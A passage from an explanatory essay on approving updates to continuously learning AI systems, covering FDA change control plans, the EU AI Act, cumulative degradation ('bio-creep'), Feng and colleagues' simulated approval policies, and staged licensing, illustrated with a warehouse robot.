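American medical-device law has the most detailed scheme for approving changes in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The maker generally has to file another submission to change it, so software that retrains every month could need twelve submissions a year.

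In 2019 the FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. In the plan, the maker describes future changes when it applies for approval of the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without applying again.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August of that year. The FDA recommends a plan with three parts, which it described at length in the guidance's December 2024 edition:

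- In the *description of modifications*, the maker lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient. It states how often it expects to update, and whether all devices will change together or each will adapt to its own hospital.
- In the *modification protocol*, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and what results a version must achieve. It keeps test data separate from training data. A version that fails stays out of use, unless the maker traces the failure to something outside the plan and tests again.
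- In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they add up to.

An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it. A maker also can't use a plan to change what the device is for.

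The FDA will consider plans for devices whose software installs its own changes, which it calls "continuous learning". It warns that they are more complex and suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates. A certified box of parameter values would be one such boundary. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

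The warehouse robot isn't a medical device, but its maker could write a similar plan. The plan would list one change, the nightly retraining of the speed-and-route component. The protocol would describe the recorded situations that each version must handle before morning, and the rate of close passes at which the warehouse goes back to the previous version. The regulator would never look at version 16, because it would already have accepted the general claim that any version that passes these tests is safe enough to use.

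Rare collisions are no easier to find overnight with a plan, so the maker would still need limits on learning or a separate monitor. The regulator would have to judge those safeguards when it approved the plan.

### How many plans exist

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) counted the plans in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices they identified as authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. The researchers checked whether the reporting on each plan covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and the arrangements for telling users. They found all four for 72% of the plans.

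Eglovitch doesn't report whether any of the 43 devices learns continuously, and there may be none. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has described an update to it in some detail. Fibresolve is locked, meaning that it does not change in use. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the maker retrained it, tested the new version against the accuracy targets set for the original, and checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. This is much like freezing the robot and releasing a new version every few months, but with fewer submissions.

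The FDA may go further. In *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance*, a post on his blog, Goryachev (2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI, and is taking comments until 19 October. By his account, the agency acknowledges in the paper that the existing approval framework suits software that stops changing.

### The European Union's rule

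Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must put it through a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". But for systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment.

This is close to the American scheme but less specific. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes. "The robot will adjust its speed and route each night" might be enough, or the provider might have to state a range for every speed. The FDA also reviews American plans itself, while providers of many high-risk systems in Europe may carry out their own conformity assessment.

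Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later inputs. The warehouse robot creates such a loop because it changes the foot traffic it learns from. Its maker could still have to explain how it addresses that loop even if the robot passes every nightly test.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. So there is no record yet of which changes authorities will accept as determined in advance.

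### Thirty updates that all pass

The device can get much worse even if everyone follows a plan exactly. Suppose a diagnostic program has a *sensitivity* of 95%, meaning it detects 95 of every 100 patients who have the disease. Under its plan, a new version may replace the current one if its sensitivity is at most half a percentage point lower. This tolerance seems reasonable because an update may lose a little sensitivity but gain something else.

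If each update uses the whole tolerance, 30 updates lower sensitivity by 15 points, to 80%. The program then misses 20 of every 100 sick patients instead of 5, even though every version passed its test. The robot that took a corner 1% faster each night went wrong in the same way.

Drug researchers often test whether a new drug is *non-inferior* to an existing one, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. If they compare each new drug only with the last, treatments can slowly deteriorate, a problem known as *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that the danger is greater for software, because makers can change it easily and quickly.

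The maker need not intend harm. It might use fewer measurements to make the program cheaper, or repeatedly fit the program too closely to its training data. But Feng and colleagues point out that drug companies have sometimes made pointless changes for profit, for instance because a product that keeps changing is hard for competitors to compare with their own.

### Six approval policies compared

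Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program whose maker keeps proposing new versions. They measured its sensitivity and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. They called an update acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. They compared six policies, running each simulation 50 times.

The table gives the program's sensitivity in three of the simulations. In "getting worse", the maker's proposals gradually deteriorate. In "up and down", they improve for a while, then alternately worsen and improve. In "more data", the maker retrains the same kind of model on a growing set of patients.

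| Policy | What a new version must be acceptable against | Getting worse, final | Up and down, final | More data, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; the original stays in use | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Nothing; every version goes into use | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | The current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
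| BAC | Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | Every version approved so far | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. The rule allows any one of these updates, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. The Reset policy approved about nine of them and lost about 7 points on each measure. The policies that looked further back approved only about one.

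Comparing proposals with the original prevented that loss but did not protect improvements. When the proposals rose and fell in quality, the program finished about 5 points lower under the Baseline policy than under Reset. The original was so weak that a version could be much worse than the current one and still pass.

BAC and BABR avoid both problems by comparing a new version with all its approved predecessors. They also deal with errors from repeated testing. If a single test has a 5% chance of approving a bad update, a maker that proposes 30 bad updates can expect one or two to be approved by chance.

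BAC, short for "bad approval count", therefore sets a budget for the expected number of bad approvals, which in the simulations was 0.2 in a window of 15 rounds. Each new test uses up some of this budget, which makes later tests stricter, and the policy restores that amount once the test leaves the window. If the window never ended, the budget would eventually run out and the policy could hardly approve any change, however good. With a window of 15 nights, the warehouse would have to accept up to about five bad approvals a year.

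BABR, "bad approval and benchmark ratios", gives the maker more budget whenever a version proves better than the last *benchmark*, an earlier version that had also proved to be an improvement. Approval alone doesn't earn more budget, because a maker could keep winning approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are about equally good.

This caution delays good updates, and patients would receive worse diagnoses in the meantime. In the simulation with more data, all the policies that allowed updates finished with a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%. But the program's average sensitivity over the simulation was 92% when the maker could release every version immediately, and only 82.5% under BAC and BABR. In another simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, the average was 79% under Blind and about 75% under BAC.

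A more serious limit is that BAC and BABR assume the patients stay much the same. In the last simulation, conditions varied in a cycle, so the ranking of two versions could reverse over time. Each proposed version was worse than the current one on average but looked better at certain moments. Under BAC, sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for a program that had never changed. Feng and colleagues advise makers to check that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy.

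That advice is awkward for field learning, since changing conditions are one of the main reasons to do it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval policies that still limit errors when the data shift. Feng and colleagues themselves suggest combining an automatic policy with a full review by human experts every couple of years.

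### What it costs to compare with the original

The FDA recommends that makers compare each new version with both the original and the last modified version. The comparison with the original would prevent the fall from 95% to 80%, because no version could be more than half a point worse than the original. But later versions could still lose earlier improvements. Suppose the program rises to 98% and then loses half a point in each of seven updates. It would end at 94.5%, even though every version passed both comparisons. To keep the gain, the maker would also have to compare each new version with the best earlier one.

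Comparing with an old version takes more data. The maker can run two versions on the same patients, and only the patients on whom they disagree help to show which is better. Let *d* be the share of sick patients on whom they disagree, and *m* the permitted loss. If the versions are really equally good, the number of sick patients needed for an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence is about

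6.2 × *d* / *m*².

If the new version disagrees with the last one on 2% of sick patients and the permitted loss is half a percentage point, the maker needs about 5,000 sick patients to test it. After thirty updates, the new version may disagree with the original on 10%, and comparing those two would take about 25,000. For a rare disease, that many patients may not exist. The maker could permit a larger loss against the original than against the last version, but the comparison with the original would then provide a weaker guarantee in exchange for needing fewer patients.

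The original version may also be a poor standard. If hospitals buy new scanners, it may do badly on the new images, and a mediocre new version could easily match it. The maker of Fibresolve avoided this by requiring the new version to meet fixed accuracy targets. However, a fixed target for overall accuracy does not protect every group of patients, so each group would need its own target or its own comparison with the original.

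Comparing the two versions in the warehouse is also difficult because the robot can't make the same delivery twice. The original version could make some of the day's deliveries, but the two versions would then meet different people. Only a simulator could give both the same encounters.

American law also uses an early version as the standard when one product is compared with another. Many makers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already there. If the older device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. However, once the FDA has cleared a changed version in a new submission, other makers can compare their devices with that version. Devices could therefore still get slowly worse over a series of submissions, although the FDA would review each one.

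### A licence in stages

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) proposes licensing autonomous systems roughly the way states license drivers. Tate, Grier and colleagues wrote it at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, for the Air Force Research Laboratory.

A driver's licence permits its holder to drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. The authority grants it on evidence such as age, a training course, a road test and the applicant's record, without claiming to have proved that the driver will never crash. Tate and colleagues would similarly permit a system to carry out stated missions in stated surroundings, and widen the permission as evidence accumulates.

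Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Tests show that it has trouble holding its course and estimating its speed in high winds, which makes it likely to hit trees or buildings. The authority could first license it for light winds over flat ground. Later it could allow strong winds or obstacles, but not both, and eventually approve general use. The drone would do useful work at each stage, and its record would help the authority decide on the next stage.

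Each permission rests on a set of assurance cases, which Tate and colleagues call *dependability cases*. They accept several kinds of evidence, including formal proofs, tests, earlier certificates for related claims and the system's record in similar surroundings. The developer's own track record may count too. For the warehouse robot, the stages might look like this:

| Permission | Evidence needed first |
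|---|---|
| Empty aisles at night, at low speed | Brake tests, simulated runs, and tests of the monitor and fallback |
| Aisles with people, with an attendant who can stop the robot | The record from empty aisles, and trials with dummies that move out from behind shelving |
| Aisles with people, without an attendant | How often the attendant had to step in, and close passes recorded by an independent sensor |
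| A second warehouse | A comparison of the two buildings, then a supervised trial in the new one |

Because a learning system changes, Tate and colleagues propose re-examining it at set intervals, after certain events, or both. They suggest comparing its decisions with a *normative oracle*, which is a standard of good behaviour and a way of scoring the system against it. The standard doesn't have to include the right answer for every situation. For example, choosing a path across rough ground is hard, but a vehicle that gets stuck has clearly chosen badly. If a monitor detects that the system's decisions increasingly depart from the standard, the authority can recall the system. If a re-examination supports only a narrower licence, the owner may be able to restore the system to its state when it first entered service.

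A licence is useful because it ties permission to a setting, so an owner can enforce a rule such as "empty aisles only" whatever the robot has learned. But the proposal is a framework that nobody had tried on a learning system. Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that testing and validation methods were not yet good enough to support fielding autonomous systems that can learn. They expected that testing such systems might never end.

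In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to present a safety case before continuing reinforcement-learning runs for the most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, whereas OpenAI's argument concerns a system that is still in training.

### How robots differ from drivers

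A road test can work in less than an hour and over a few miles because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. She doesn't check whether the applicant can recognise children in both red and blue coats, or whether he cares about not hitting people, because nearly everyone who can pass the test can do the first and cares about the second. She has no such knowledge about a newly trained robot, which may stop for people at two metres and at four but not at three. A robot therefore needs a much longer examination than a person does, and the examiner can infer less from a good result about situations she didn't test.

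People also change slowly. A driver may become careless or lose some of her sight, but this takes years, so an authority can reasonably go a long time without reviewing her licence. Retraining changes the warehouse robot overnight, so a licence for one version would no longer apply the next morning. The authority would have to license the machine rather than a single version of it, and examine most thoroughly the parts that retraining cannot alter.

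The largest difference between robots and human drivers is that robots can be copies of each other. A driver who picks up a bad habit endangers the people near her own car. Suppose 1,000 robots share one set of learned parameters and each makes 200 deliveries a day. If one night's update makes them hit someone on 1 in 1,000 deliveries, they will hit about 200 people the next day. A single robot with the same update would hit someone about once every five days.

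The maker can reduce this danger by sending an update to ten robots first. Those ten would strike about two people on the first day, and the maker could withdraw the update before the others received it. But there is about a 14% chance that the ten robots would strike no one that day and the update would look safe. A longer trial would catch more bad updates, but then the fleet could no longer learn every night.

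Copying also has advantages. One examination of a frozen version applies to every robot that runs it, while each human driver has to take her own test. A thousand robots running the same version could make, in little more than a day, the 219,000 deliveries needed to test for a collision rate of one per robot per year. A warehouse that kept a copy of an earlier version can also reinstall it, as long as it still suits the building, whereas a driver can't go back to how she used to drive.
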